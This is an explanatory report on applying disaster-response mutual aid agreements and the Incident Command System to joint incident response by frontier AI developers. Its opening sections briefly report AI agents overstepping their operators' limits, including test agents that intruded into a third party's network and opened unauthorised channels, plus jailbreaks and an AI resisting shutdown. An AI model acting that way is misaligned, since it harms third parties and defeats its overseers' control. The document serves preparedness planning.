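# Mutual Aid Agreements and the Incident Command System as a Model for Joint Responses by AI Developers

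## Shared AI incidents and the two tools borrowed from disaster response

American fire services, states and federal agencies respond to disasters together through two standing arrangements, mutual aid agreements and the Incident Command System (ICS). A mutual aid agreement is a contract or compact, signed before any emergency, that lets the parties ask one another for people and equipment on agreed terms. ICS is a standard set of roles, plans and procedures for managing an emergency with people from several organisations. Both arrangements exist to help crews with different employers, radios and chiefs work together, for example when a fire crosses a county line and needs crews from both sides.

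Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, face a similar difficulty and so far have many fewer arrangements for handling it. The handful of companies compete hard, but they share some suppliers and many customers, so a problem at one can affect the rest.

### What makes an incident shared

A shared incident is an event involving AI models that no single developer can contain, because it affects, or could recur at, several developers or their suppliers and users. Whether an incident is shared does not depend on how much harm it causes. A developer that leaks a million customers' records through its own faulty database has a serious incident, but it can fix the database itself. A trick that gets every commercial model to give out dangerous instructions is a shared incident even if it has not hurt anyone yet, because no one company can fix it.

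The term overlaps with "control incident", in which AI agents (systems that use tools and act on their own towards a goal) take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits their operator set. That definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from three American agencies: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies write "super intelligence" where most people write "AI". The definition excludes an agent that obeys a hostile prompt planted by an attacker, because somebody instructed it.

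A control incident is not always a shared one. If an agent oversteps its limits in a sealed test, for reasons specific to that test, the incident concerns only the company that ran it. A shared incident can also occur without any agent misbehaving, as when thieves copy a model. In slides from May 2026, NIST sorted AI incidents another way, into attacks on AI systems and harms from their misuse or malfunction. Both categories include shared incidents.

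### Five kinds of shared incident

Sometimes one developer's agents harm another organisation. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) recounts how, in 2026, about seven hundred agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability carried out a multi-day intrusion into a third party. A developer in this position can stop its agents and read their logs, but it cannot see everything they changed inside the victim's network and has no right to go in and look. The victim can see the intrusion but may not know who is responsible. In its readiness checklist, SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks companies whether their plans cover a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their own customers. It also asks whether they could switch to a model under their own control if their usual provider's model refused to process the evidence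 during an incident.

The same weakness can also exist in several developers' models. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its safeguards, and it works on four companies' chatbots. The first company to learn of it can repair its own model but can't inspect its rivals' safeguards or repair their models, and publishing the details to warn them would inform attackers too. The weakness may instead be a behaviour learned in training. Simon reports that OpenAI has suggested its agents' tendency to open unauthorised channels came from the way it trained them to work in groups. Another developer using similar methods would badly want to know this, and would depend on OpenAI to tell it.

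Third, an incident can reach several developers through a common supplier. An intruder might break into a contractor that tests models for three developers and quietly alter its software. Each developer would notice odd results and probably suspect its own model. Only the contractor could compare all three sets of results, and its contracts might forbid it to discuss one client with another. The developers also couldn't clean up the contractor's systems from outside.

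Theft of model weights is different because it cannot be undone. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy can run it without the developer's monitoring. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) includes theft by a foreign actor as one of its three emergency scenarios. The developer can secure what it has left, but it cannot recall the copy or see where the thief runs it. Locating the copy may require help from cloud companies and intelligence agencies, and the developer's competitors will be among the organisations that need a warning about what the stolen model can do.

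The last kind of incident, in which one attacker uses several companies' models, is the hardest to notice. The attacker might ask one model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, another to write code that exploits it, and a third to draft the email that delivers the code. Each request might pass for ordinary work. If one developer becomes suspicious and closes the account, the attacker can continue with another company's model. To see the whole campaign, someone has to compare the companies' records, which contain customers' private conversations and clues to how each company detects abuse.

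### Why sharing and reporting do not add up to a response

A lone developer in these cases lacks information, but it also lacks people, access and authority, which more information does not supply. This distinction is central to *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief published in May 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. People often use the three terms in the title interchangeably, but the Forum distinguishes them by timing, direction and purpose.

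Information sharing is continuous, runs in every direction and happens mostly before anything has gone wrong. It is meant for learning and prevention, and it depends on trust, because companies stop contributing once they fear that a regulator, a rival or a plaintiff will use what they said. Incident reporting begins with an event that meets defined criteria. The developer notifies a designated authority, usually because a law or an agreement requires it, and the information flows one way. Incident response means containing the event, limiting the damage and recovering, in real time and often without knowing exactly what has happened.

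In the jailbreak example, a company shares information when it tells its peers about the trick. It reports when it notifies an agency that someone has used the trick to do serious harm. Responding means that engineers build a filter overnight, test whether it works, and get someone to decide whether to take the model offline in the meantime.

A company could do the first two perfectly and still have nobody to do the third. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond, and that a body that can receive reports may be unable to act on them. It wants institutions to develop designated staff, protocols and internal coordination alongside any reporting duty. Early reports may not help responders much, because deadlines that assume the cause has already been analyzed tend to produce unreliable reports.

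*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have a company notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency could coordinate emergency containment. To do that, the agency needs people who understand the model, access to the systems where it runs, and the authority to order action. Such people are scarce, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, describes technical expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in a handful of companies. Many of those best able to help a developer in difficulty therefore work for its competitors. Yet the Forum's list of who might support a developer from outside includes lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and government bodies, but not other developers.

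Policy has moved faster on reporting AI incidents than on responding to them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the White House told developers in October 2026 to disclose incidents immediately. But a report on a roundtable in Athens by The Future Society (2026), an AI governance non-profit, includes the heading "Response capacity exists on paper only".

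### What mutual aid and incident command each settle

Mutual aid agreements set out who may ask for help, what the other side will lend, who pays, and who is responsible if something goes wrong. *Over reliant and underprepared* (2026), an interview study of American first responders, gives the example of two neighbouring fire departments agreeing beforehand that both will respond to a large fire at the same time. Responders call this automatic aid, the form of mutual aid that doesn't have to be requested each time. The interviewees attributed much of its success to standing relationships between agencies, and in three interviews they said the same habits had carried over into cybersecurity. Agreements can also cover data, and according to *Situational Awareness as the Imperative Capability for Disaster Resilience* (2025), they usually specify how often the parties update it, in what format,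 and how long each may keep it. AI developers would need such clauses early on, because their most useful contribution might be a set of logs.

ICS settles who directs the work once help has arrived. It grew out of California wildfires where help was plentiful but badly organised. On a personal blog, James Duffy describes dozens of departments turning up with incompatible radios and different meanings for the same command. Several incident commanders gave conflicting orders to the same crews, and twenty firefighters might stand at one burning building while other areas had none. ICS gives everyone common roles and terms and a single plan, while each organisation keeps its legal authority.

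An organisation can have either tool without the other, but each works less well alone. Suppose a developer asks a rival for six security engineers. Without a mutual aid agreement, the lawyers may spend the first two days on confidentiality and liability while the engineers wait. With an agreement but no command system, the engineers arrive promptly but take instructions from the host's security chief, its head of research and a government official, who may want different things.

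### How far the idea has developed

Wasil and colleagues made the general case for preparing for AI emergencies in July 2024, before any scheme of this kind. They examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to three events: a model escaping human control, the theft of model weights, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They argued that governments should prepare for plausible AI threats even if nobody can put a probability on them, just as they already prepare for terrorism and pandemics without knowing when or in what form these will come. They noted that AI was absent from the National Preparedness Report, and their recommendations included an emergency preparedness unit, plans with defined triggers, regular drills, a hotline staffed by specialists and a clearer division of duties among agencies. These recommendations were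 addressed to government and treated developers mainly as companies to interview and audit.

A year later, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) also addressed developers in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They found that the companies' published safety frameworks took no consistent approach to escalation, and that there was no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They asked developers to write escalation protocols, rehearse them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. The federal guidance of October 2026 has since provided a common definition of a control incident and recommended drills. But it leaves each organisation to set its own severity scoring and lists severity scores among the areas for future work, so there is still no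 agreed threshold at which one company's incident becomes a shared one.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how Chinese authorities have begun extending their national emergency framework to advanced AI. The framework's four phases are prevention, warning, response and recovery.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that even safeguards that work 99% of the time will sometimes fail, and that developers' safety policies say little about how they would then act together. The paper grants that prevention still matters most where the survival of humanity is at stake. The gap exists partly because the company that keeps people and equipment on standby pays for them, while everyone benefits.

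Nobody appears to have published a detailed scheme that applies mutual aid agreements or ICS to AI developers. The closest is a short passage by Simon, who studied disaster communication before turning to AI agents. Simon helped Israeli and Jordanian responders write a joint procedure for using social media in an earthquake, and proposes that AI laboratories, cloud providers and regulators develop a similar procedure by consensus. It would include a common definition of a reportable incident, a preserved record of the evidence and agreed terms on which outsiders may examine it. These would be useful foundations, but they do not cover the loan of staff or who would direct them.

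Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies file their plans in advance, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would compare the filings and look for gaps. It would be useful for developers to know what to expect from the others, but a filed plan doesn't oblige anyone to help, and Mengesha admits that companies might file plans they can't carry out. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) works out containment in more detail, with automatic circuit breakers for accidents and an escalating series of deliberate shutdowns for an AI system that resists control. The proposal covers what to switch off, but not how staff from several companies would do it together.

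Other publications identify the gap without filling it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) calls for assigning responsibility for the response before an incident happens. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for clear roles along the supply chain and defined authority to take disruptive steps such as disabling an application. Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, sketches a division of responsibility that begins with preserving the evidence, and offers it as an early draft for criticism. After a workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also listed clarifying responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

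The fire service's methods may not transfer easily to AI. Mengesha gives three reasons that apply to any borrowed regime: harms from AI do not fall into tidy categories, there may be too little time to learn from mistakes, and older regimes had decades to build trust. Competition is a fourth reason. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the companies as being in a "furious race". A fire chief who lends an engine goes without it for a day or two, but a developer that lets a rival's engineers into its systems may show them how its models work.

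## How the Incident Command System organises several agencies

### The fires of 1970 and the FIRESCOPE programme

The California wildfires that led to ICS burned between September 22 and October 4, 1970. Hot, dry winds drove 17 major fires across half a million acres of southern California, killing 16 people and destroying nearly 700 buildings. The federal, state, county and local fire services cooperated well, according to Chase (1980) in *FIRESCOPE*, a Forest Service research report, but no office had an up-to-date picture of all the fires, so the agencies struggled to decide which fire should get the next available crews. Radio traffic was so heavy that units on the fire lines had trouble reaching one another, and the agencies used different terms, procedures and organisational structures.

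The U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* also lists several failures in the chain of command. Too many people reported to one supervisor, lines of authority were unclear, and agencies hardly planned together. Probably the worst problem, in the Forest Service's view, was that commanders left their objectives vague or never stated them. StatPearls, a medical reference work, also mentions "freelancing", in which crews sent themselves to a fire and worked without coordinating with anyone. These problems made each other worse, because a supervisor with twenty crews cannot keep track of them all, and crews who can't get an answer start making their own decisions.

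A House subcommittee recommended $900,000 for research on fire command and control. Research at the laboratory in Riverside, California, was to concentrate on detecting and mapping fires from the air. Researchers and fire agencies soon concluded that the agencies also needed a way to plan and act on such information together. The resulting programme was FIRESCOPE (Firefighting Resources of Southern California Organized for Potential Emergencies). Its seven partners were the Forest Service, two California state agencies, the Los Angeles city fire department and the fire departments of Los Angeles, Santa Barbara and Ventura counties. They developed ICS for managing an incident and a companion system for sharing scarce resources among several incidents.

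The designers wanted ICS to suit incidents of any size, to be affordable, and to be standard enough that people from different places could quickly form one organisation. They also wanted agencies to use it for routine work, so a captain who runs small fires under ICS already knows the system when a large one starts.

The fire agencies were slow to reach agreement. FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System* dates the partners' formal agreement on common terms and procedures to 1976, the first successful use of parts of ICS on wildfires to 1978, and wide use in southern California to 1981. A later FIRESCOPE progress report dates the first system-wide test of the resource-sharing half, an exercise called "Top Hat", to 1982. Chase admits that the partners accepted the basic concepts but never fully agreed on the design, and disagreed over details such as radio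 systems and data standards. The agencies took about six years to agree on common terms even though they had federal money, a recent disaster and no commercial rivalry, so AI developers should probably not expect to move faster without effort.

Wildfire agencies across the country adopted ICS with small changes in the early 1980s. A presidential directive in 2003 led to the National Incident Management System (NIMS), which combines ICS with common rules for managing resources and communications in every kind of emergency. Agencies that want federal preparedness aid must comply with NIMS, but according to StatPearls, evidence that ICS improves outcomes is lacking.

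The third edition of NIMS, from October 2017, is still current, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses it in its training course *Major Components of NIMS*. Two documents from 2026 suggest that NIMS will stay in use. The Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* (2026) restates the department's legal duty to use NIMS and sets minimum training for its staff. In May, a council reviewing FEMA recommended keeping the NIMS standards, according to NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026). The council also proposed adding volunteers and private-sector responders to the national system for recording qualifications, which could eventually make it easier to check a company engineer's credentials during an emergency.

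### The commander and the staff

An ICS organisation starts with one person, the incident commander, who is responsible for the objectives and overall management of the response, and at first for every other function too. According to FEMA's *Resources for Senior Officials* (2019), each function stays with the supervisor above it until that supervisor delegates it. At a small grass fire, for example, the captain of the only engine directs the hoses, plans the next hour, orders more water and answers the local reporter's questions.

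As the work grows, the commander can hand parts of it to four sections, each under one chief. The operations section does the work that ends the emergency, such as digging fire lines or rescuing people, and most responders belong to it. The planning section tracks the situation and every crew, forecasts what may happen next, writes the plan and keeps the records. Logistics supplies food, transport, radios and places to work. Finance and administration records hours and costs and handles contracts and claims, and the commander sets it up only if the agencies need it.

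The four chiefs make up the general staff. They and their deputies can come from any agency, but a deputy must be fully qualified to take over the chief's job. FEMA advises against merging two sections even when one person is temporarily running both, because keeping them separate makes it easier to hand one over later.

Three more officers, the command staff, report directly to the commander. The public information officer deals with the press and the public. The safety officer looks for hazards to responders and has emergency authority to stop unsafe acts. The liaison officer is the contact for organisations that are helping but do not share command. Each of these organisations sends a representative who can make decisions for it without calling headquarters. The commander can add other advisers, such as a lawyer.

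Some incidents also require investigators to find out who or what caused them. FEMA calls this the intelligence and investigations function and gives disease outbreaks and cyber incidents as examples. Investigators collect and protect evidence while other responders are still trying to contain the damage. The commander may place them in planning, in operations, on the command staff or in a section of their own. An AI incident would often need this function from the first hour, because responders might not know whether the cause was an attacker, a software fault or the model's own behaviour.

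On a large incident, the commander stops directing crews and mostly sets objectives, chooses people, approves plans and settles problems that the chiefs cannot. FEMA describes the job as managing the organization rather than the incident.

### Common terms and span of control

ICS gives standard names to jobs, equipment and places. An early official manual, *Operational System Description* (1981), told responders to speak plain English on the radio instead of codes. It also gave each level of the organisation its own title, unrelated to a person's usual rank. A chief runs a section, a director runs a branch, and a supervisor runs a division or group. Someone who has never met the "planning section chief" will still know what that person does.

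Names for equipment work the same way. A strike team is a set number of units of the same kind, such as fire engines, while a task force mixes different kinds, such as two engines, a bulldozer and a hand crew (firefighters who clear vegetation with hand tools). Both have a leader and shared communications. Units that vary in power or size, such as helicopters, have a standard type that shows what each can do. A commander who orders a strike team of engines therefore knows roughly what will arrive, even from an unfamiliar department.

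Everyone in the organisation has exactly one supervisor, a principle known as unity of command. People may share information with anybody, but orders go down the chain of command. For example, a hand crew can warn a neighbouring crew that the wind has changed but cannot order it to move.

Span of control is the number of people or units one supervisor directs. FEMA recommends five, and its training course *NIMS Management* gives a normal range of three to seven. FEMA calls the figure a guideline because the right number depends on the task, the danger, the supervisor's experience and how easily people can communicate. The leader of a hand crew, for instance, normally supervises more than five people.

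The manual gives an example of how to avoid having too many units report to one person. An operations chief is directing five units when two more strike teams arrive. The chief puts six of the seven into two divisions, each with a supervisor, and keeps direct control only of a helicopter. The chief then has three direct reports instead of seven. Divisions cover areas of ground, while groups do a particular job, such as rescue, wherever it is needed. If there are too many divisions and groups for one chief, the chief adds branches above them.

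The number of teams a commander can direct grows quickly with each layer of supervision. According to Firehouse's *The Ten Command-ments of Intelligent & Safe Fireground Operations*, a commander with five branch directors, each directing five divisions or groups of five teams, can have 125 teams at work without anyone at those levels exceeding a span of control of five. If every team were a twenty-person crew, they would total 2,500 people. The manual advises supervisors to prepare for the next layer before they need it, because an organisation is hardest to manage when it is growing fast.

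### One planning cycle

The incident action plan contains the objectives, assignments and safety rules for one operational period, usually 12 to 24 hours. A commander can explain the plan aloud at a small fire, but FEMA recommends writing it down once an incident will outlast one period, becomes more complex or involves several agencies. According to FEMA, responders complete the first step below once and repeat the others every period.

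1. The first commander finds out what is happening and briefs the crews on a simple plan, often with information missing. If someone else takes over, that person gets a briefing too.
2. The commander sets the objectives for the next period. They should be specific enough for people to tell later whether they met them. "Keep the fire west of the canyon road until 6 a.m." is a better objective than "protect the town".
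3. The commander meets the command and general staff to explain the objectives and choose a general approach. The operations chief then works out tactics and the crews and equipment they require.
4. The operations chief leads a tactics meeting with the logistics chief, the safety officer and someone from planning. They may find that the tactics need a bulldozer nobody has, or would put a crew on a slope with no escape route.
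5. Staff assign particular crews and arrange supplies. At the planning meeting that follows, they go over the complete plan, and the command and general staff confirm that they can support it.
6. The planning section prepares the final version, and the incident commander approves it.
7. The new period opens with a briefing. Supervisors receive the plan, ask questions and then brief their own people, who carry it out.
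8. During the period, staff record the results against the objectives. The commander uses them to keep, change or replace the objectives for the next period, and the cycle returns to step 2.

FEMA warns against delaying the planning meeting in the hope of better information. During a fast-moving incident another report is always on the way, and the next shift needs its assignments on time. If conditions change after the commander has approved the plan, the operations chief can adjust it without waiting for the next planning cycle.

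A full planning cycle suits an incident that lasts for days. FEMA accepts that responders may not have a formal plan for the first period of an emergency that comes without warning. AI developers might have to cut off a model's access to outside systems within minutes, so they would rely heavily on the first oral plan and on decisions made before the incident.

After an incident, the people involved hold an after-action review. They compare what they set out to do with what happened, work out why the two differed and decide what to change. FEMA advises them to hold the review soon after the incident, keep the discussion confidential and focus on what went wrong instead of whom to blame.

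### Who holds authority and how it moves

An incident commander's legal authority comes from the organisation responsible for the place or problem, not from the title. The organisation grants it either through its standing policies or through a delegation of authority, a statement in which a senior official gives the commander specified powers and responsibilities. Many agencies require a written delegation before anyone can take over as commander.

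FEMA provides a sample letter in which an official delegates complete management of an incident to a commander, makes the commander accountable for it and asks for regular updates. The official also lists priorities and limits, including the safety of responders and the public, and spending in proportion to what is at risk. One clause leaves objectives, strategy and tactics to the incident management team within ten miles of the incident. The official still sets policy and can issue further guidance, but leaves the daily decisions to the commander.

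An official delegates authority to a commander. In a transfer of command, that commander hands it over to another, for instance when a more qualified person arrives or a shift ends. The outgoing commander briefs the incoming one on everything needed to continue safely. Someone must then notify all personnel, or two people may end up giving orders at once.

Under single command, one incident commander sets the objectives and approves the plan. This is normal when an incident falls within one agency's jurisdiction, meaning the area or subject over which it has legal authority. Other agencies can send hundreds of people without sharing command.

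Unified command is for incidents that no single agency has the authority or resources to manage alone. Representatives of the responsible agencies share command, with no overall commander above them. Together they set one list of objectives, approve one incident action plan and establish one system for ordering resources. They also agree on one operations chief, who must have full authority to carry out the plan's tactics. The members settle their differences while planning and let the operations chief direct the work, because several commanders giving separate orders to the same crews would bring back the confusion of 1970.

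This arrangement changed as ICS developed. In Chase's 1980 account, each agency normally had its own incident commander in charge within its boundaries, and the agencies coordinated their plans at a shared command post. By December 1981, under the official manual, one operations chief was in charge of carrying out the joint plan across all the boundaries.

Each agency still keeps its legal authority and remains responsible for its own people and equipment. The operations chief has operational control, which is the power to assign tasks to people during the incident, but their own agency remains their employer. Mutual aid agreements set the terms on which agencies lend their people. Chase adds that crews from an assisting agency usually stay together under their own supervisors, who take direction from the agency in charge.

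Unified command depends on its members being able to agree. FEMA expects them to establish procedures for joint decisions, but if they have not settled how to break a deadlock, they may have to consult their superiors while the incident gets worse. Reaching agreement also becomes harder as more people join.

Membership therefore depends on responsibility for the incident rather than on how much help an organisation brings. Fire Engineering's *Unified Command at Wildfires* describes a case in which more people volunteered for the command than belonged in it. The final command comprised the commander of the first management team and members from the county sheriff's office, the state fish and game department, the state water-quality agency and the Environmental Protection Agency. The others became agency representatives working with the liaison officer, and many later served as technical specialists.

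By this test, an AI developer that lent engineers to a competitor would be an assisting party, and the loan would not by itself give it a place in the unified command. Private organisations can sometimes have a place, though. The 1981 manual allowed agencies to include landowners or their representatives in the command structure.

Area command adds a level above several incident commanders. FIRESCOPE's *Managing Large Scale Incidents* (2020) recommends it for incidents near each other that compete for the same resources, or for one very large incident with several management teams. The area commander sets overall priorities, moves scarce resources between incidents and makes sure the commanders' objectives do not conflict. Each incident commander keeps a separate organisation and plan, but must accept the area commander's priorities and may have to change tactics if a helicopter is sent to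 another incident.

If the incidents involve several jurisdictions, the area command should also be unified. FIRESCOPE advises agencies to put the area commander's powers in writing beforehand and practise using them, because setting up an area command from nothing takes a long time. Agencies have used area command for the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the Northridge earthquake, the recovery of the space shuttle Columbia and a golf tournament.

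### Command and coordination

Command is the right to give orders under a law, a regulation or a delegation of authority. Coordination means exchanging information and arranging support among organisations that may have no authority to give one another orders. A chart in training slides from the Idaho Office of Emergency Management (2021) lists incident and area commanders under command, and emergency operations centres and coordination groups under coordination.

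| Body | Main decisions | Authority over responders |
|---|---|---|
| Incident commander or unified command | Objectives, strategy and action plan for one incident | Yes, normally through the operations chief |
| Area command | Priorities and shared resources for several incidents | Yes, through the incident commanders |
| Emergency operations centre | Information, supplies and policy questions beyond a commander's authority | No |
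| Coordination group | Priorities and scarce resources across agencies and incidents | No |

An emergency operations centre is usually a place where a city, county or state brings together officials and support staff, who might find shelters for evacuees or ask another county for ambulances. FIRESCOPE says that the centre's staff should support the response but not manage what happens at the scene. A mayor who phones a fire crew from the centre and tells it to save a particular building has broken the chain of command, even if the request is sensible.

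A coordination group consists of senior officials, or their representatives, from organisations that are affected by the incident or have committed resources to it. It can also include businesses and voluntary organisations, according to FEMA's *MAC Group Definition and Composition*. The group makes policy decisions and chooses between competing requests. It does not need its own building, and according to the Idaho slides, a coordination system may be as simple as a teleconference.

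FIRESCOPE recommends prioritising incidents by danger to life first. It also lists threats to property and critical infrastructure, the complexity of the incident, and environmental and economic damage. Officials should use forecasts for the next 12 to 72 hours as well as current conditions, because the fire most likely to reach a town tomorrow may not be the largest one now.

The distinction between coordination and command is less clear when resources are short. If a coordination group gives the last two helicopters to another fire, the incident commander may have to abandon part of the plan, even though the group has not given orders to any crew. FIRESCOPE also accepts that agency heads may sometimes guide an incident or area commander directly, since they delegate the commander's authority. They should, however, avoid giving instructions to people below the commander.

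### A fire that crosses a city, a county and federal land

Suppose a grass fire starts on the edge of a city. County land lies to the east, with a national forest beyond it. The captain of the first city engine takes command and runs the response alone. Half an hour later, a more senior city fire officer arrives, receives a briefing and takes over. Every crew hears about the change by radio. Three county engines come to help, and they take assignments through the city's chain of command because the fire is still entirely within the city.

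By four o'clock, the wind is pushing the fire towards the county line. The city commander appoints a qualified county officer as deputy, which the 1981 manual suggests as an option when an incident threatens to cross a boundary. The city remains in sole command, but the county now has someone who knows the plan and could take on a larger role.

The fire crosses the city-county line at five. The city and county fire chiefs delegate authority to their representatives, who form a unified command at one command post. Under the manual, they can choose an operations chief based on which agency has the most territory or resources involved, legal requirements, or individual qualifications. They keep the city's operations chief for the evening because most of the crews are from the city and already know that officer's plan.

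Overnight the fire spreads into the national forest, and a Forest Service officer with authority delegated by the agency joins the unified command. Most of the fire is now on county land, so the three commanders choose a county operations chief for the next operational period, with deputies from the city and the Forest Service. The chief oversees city, county and federal branches, an arrangement the manual recommends when agencies can best manage their own resources.

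At the morning objectives meeting, the county commander wants bulldozers to cut the shortest line between the fire and a housing estate. The Forest Service commander wants to keep them out of a protected valley. They agree to hold the fire along a ridge road and to use bulldozers in the valley only if the fire crosses the road. All three commanders approve the plan. From then on, the operations chief directs the crews and can send city engines to the housing estate, even though it is outside the city.

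Other organisations take part in different ways. If the county sheriff has legal responsibility for evacuations, the sheriff's office has a good case for joining the unified command. The power company's representative arranges with the liaison officer for engineers to disconnect the lines. Staff at the county emergency operations centre open shelters and look for more buses.

On the second day, another fire starts fifteen miles away, and both fires need the same helicopters. The agencies establish a unified area command. The commanders at each fire still run the response there, but the area command decides which fire gets each helicopter. Fires are also burning in other parts of the state, so a coordination group decides how many helicopters the area can have.

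On the fourth day, crews put out the last of the fire in the city, and the city's commander leaves the unified command after briefing the other two. The county's commander does the same a day later, when only the forest is still burning. The Forest Service officer becomes the sole incident commander, and another Forest Service officer takes over as operations chief. Two city engines stay for another night, taking their assignments from the Forest Service.

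## How mutual aid agreements work

Agencies use mutual aid agreements to settle in advance questions that ICS does not. When the two city engines stay another night in the national forest, someone has to pay the crews' overtime. If an engine damages a private bridge, the owner will want to know whom to sue, and if a firefighter breaks a leg, someone has to cover the medical bills. The city may also want its engines back if a fire starts at home.

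The main agreement between American states is the Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC). An interstate compact is a contract that each member state passes as law, in essentially the same words. EMAC began as a regional compact that southern governors created in 1993 in response to Hurricane Andrew, which had devastated southern Florida the year before. They opened it to every state in 1995, and Congress gave its consent in *Public Law 104-321* (1996). Four states belonged at first, and now all 50 do, along with the District of Columbia and several territories.

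### The compact clause by clause

A state can use the compact only after its governor has declared an emergency or disaster, except for joint exercises and training. Each state has an authorised representative, and the compact covers only requests that one representative makes to another. A sheriff who asks a friend in another state for help may well get it, but the compact's legal protections won't apply. The representative can ask by phone and confirm in writing within 30 days. The request must describe the type of help, the people and equipment needed, how long they are needed, when and where they should report, and whom to contact there.

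Under Article IV, a state that receives a request must take the steps necessary to provide help, but may hold back whatever resources it needs to reasonably protect itself. Helping is voluntary in practice, because the compact has no procedure for challenging a state's judgement of what it needs and no penalty for refusing.

Under Article V, a nurse or engineer licensed in their home state counts as licensed in the state that asked for that skill, within any limits that state's governor sets. Without this clause, a nurse might have to apply for a new licence before treating anyone there.

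Suppose a Georgia road crew knocks down a garden wall while clearing debris in Florida. Under Article VI, the crew members count as Florida's agents for liability and immunity purposes, so the owner would have to seek any compensation from Florida. Georgia and its workers are not liable for what they do in good faith. Good faith does not include wilful misconduct, gross negligence or recklessness.

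If one of the crew falls off the truck, however, Georgia pays the injury compensation as though the accident had happened at home, and it can't pass that cost on to Florida under Article IX. Florida does have to reimburse Georgia for the cost of providing the service and running the equipment, and for any damage to the truck. Georgia can waive all or part of the bill, and the two states can agree in advance to divide the costs differently.

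A state can leave by repealing the law it passed to join. The withdrawal takes effect 30 days after the governor notifies the other members, and the state must still meet any obligations it took on before that date.

The compact settles these matters between states, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC)* notes that it does not settle them between cities or counties. This gap is important because most fire engines and ambulances belong to local governments. A 2007 review by Congress's audit office, GAO's *Emergency Management Assistance Compact*, found that 38 states had agreements that let them send local crews through EMAC, but only 16 could send people from private companies. In Indiana, one of the 16, the governor made private health workers temporary state employees after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 so that they could go to Mississippi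 with the same protections as permanent staff.

### Who gives the orders

Under Article IV, forces on loan "continue under the command and control of their regular leaders", but their units come under the "operational control" of the receiving state's emergency authorities. In the Georgia example, a Florida official can tell the crew's leader to clear a certain road by evening, and the leader decides who drives and who handles the chainsaw. The Florida official cannot discipline crew members or change their pay, because they still work for Georgia.

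This division of authority fits the ICS rule that each person has one supervisor, and it probably makes governors more willing to lend the National Guard, each state's part-time military force. Iowa's troops can purify water wherever Mississippi needs it while staying under their own governor's command.

The states divide financial responsibility in roughly the same way. Florida chooses the work, so it bears the risk of damage to other people's property. Georgia covers the cost of injuries to its workers because it remains their employer.

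The compact does not define "command and control" or "operational control", though, and it has no clause for a crew leader who thinks an assignment is too dangerous. ICS gives the safety officer authority to stop unsafe acts, but two states that want the crew's own leader to have a veto would need to write it into their terms. Lent police officers have the same powers as local ones, except that they can make arrests only if the receiving state specifically authorises it.

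### One request from start to finish

Suppose a hurricane knocks out the water supply in several Mississippi towns. The governor declares an emergency, and the state's emergency managers tell EMAC's leadership that they may need help from other states. They can also ask for what members call an "A-Team", a small team of experienced emergency managers who come to handle the requests.

The team emails every member to ask for a water purification unit, or approaches one state directly. Tennessee offers a unit with twenty operators for two weeks. Officials from the two states then discuss details such as where the operators will sleep, who will supply the fuel and what the mission should cost. Under the procedure GAO described in 2007, the two states settled the terms on a shared form. Mississippi signed the request, Tennessee added the details of its offer and signed, and Mississippi signed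 again to accept.

Before the unit leaves, Tennessee lists the people and equipment it is sending. The unit reports to the agreed place, where a Mississippi official gives its leader an assignment. Two weeks later, the operators pack up and go home.

Tennessee then sends Mississippi a claim with its payroll records, receipts and evidence of any damage. Mississippi checks the claim and pays. If the president has declared a disaster, Mississippi can ask FEMA to cover eligible costs, but it owes Tennessee the money whether or not FEMA agrees. A state with a ruined coastline may not have the cash, so Tennessee may have to wait until the federal money arrives.

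### What happened after Katrina

New York requested 26 people through EMAC after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It had joined the compact only after the attacks, and its officials told GAO that joining brought help sooner. About 2,500 people went to Florida after the hurricanes of 2004. After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita struck the Gulf Coast in 2005, states sent about 66,000 people under the compact, roughly 46,500 of them from the National Guard. The 19,500 civilians included 6,882 law enforcement officers and 2,825 fire and hazardous-materials responders. On September 10, more than half of the out-of-state personnel responding to Katrina had been sent through EMAC.

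Helping on this scale would have been much harder if every state had needed to negotiate liability and licences with Louisiana that week. But GAO found that EMAC's procedures, which worked well for small deployments, had not kept up with its growth. Until 2004, states had mostly borrowed emergency managers to work in their operations centres. Now they were borrowing search teams and police to work in flooded towns, and nobody had written equally clear guidance on how to receive these teams.

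Some requests were only for "search and rescue", which could mean helicopters or dogs, and clearing this up delayed teams by three days or more. The first firefighters sent to New Orleans expected food, transport and beds on arrival, but found none and had to look for supplies themselves before they could start work. In Mississippi, state health officials asked a visiting medical team to complete licence applications, although the compact had made them unnecessary.

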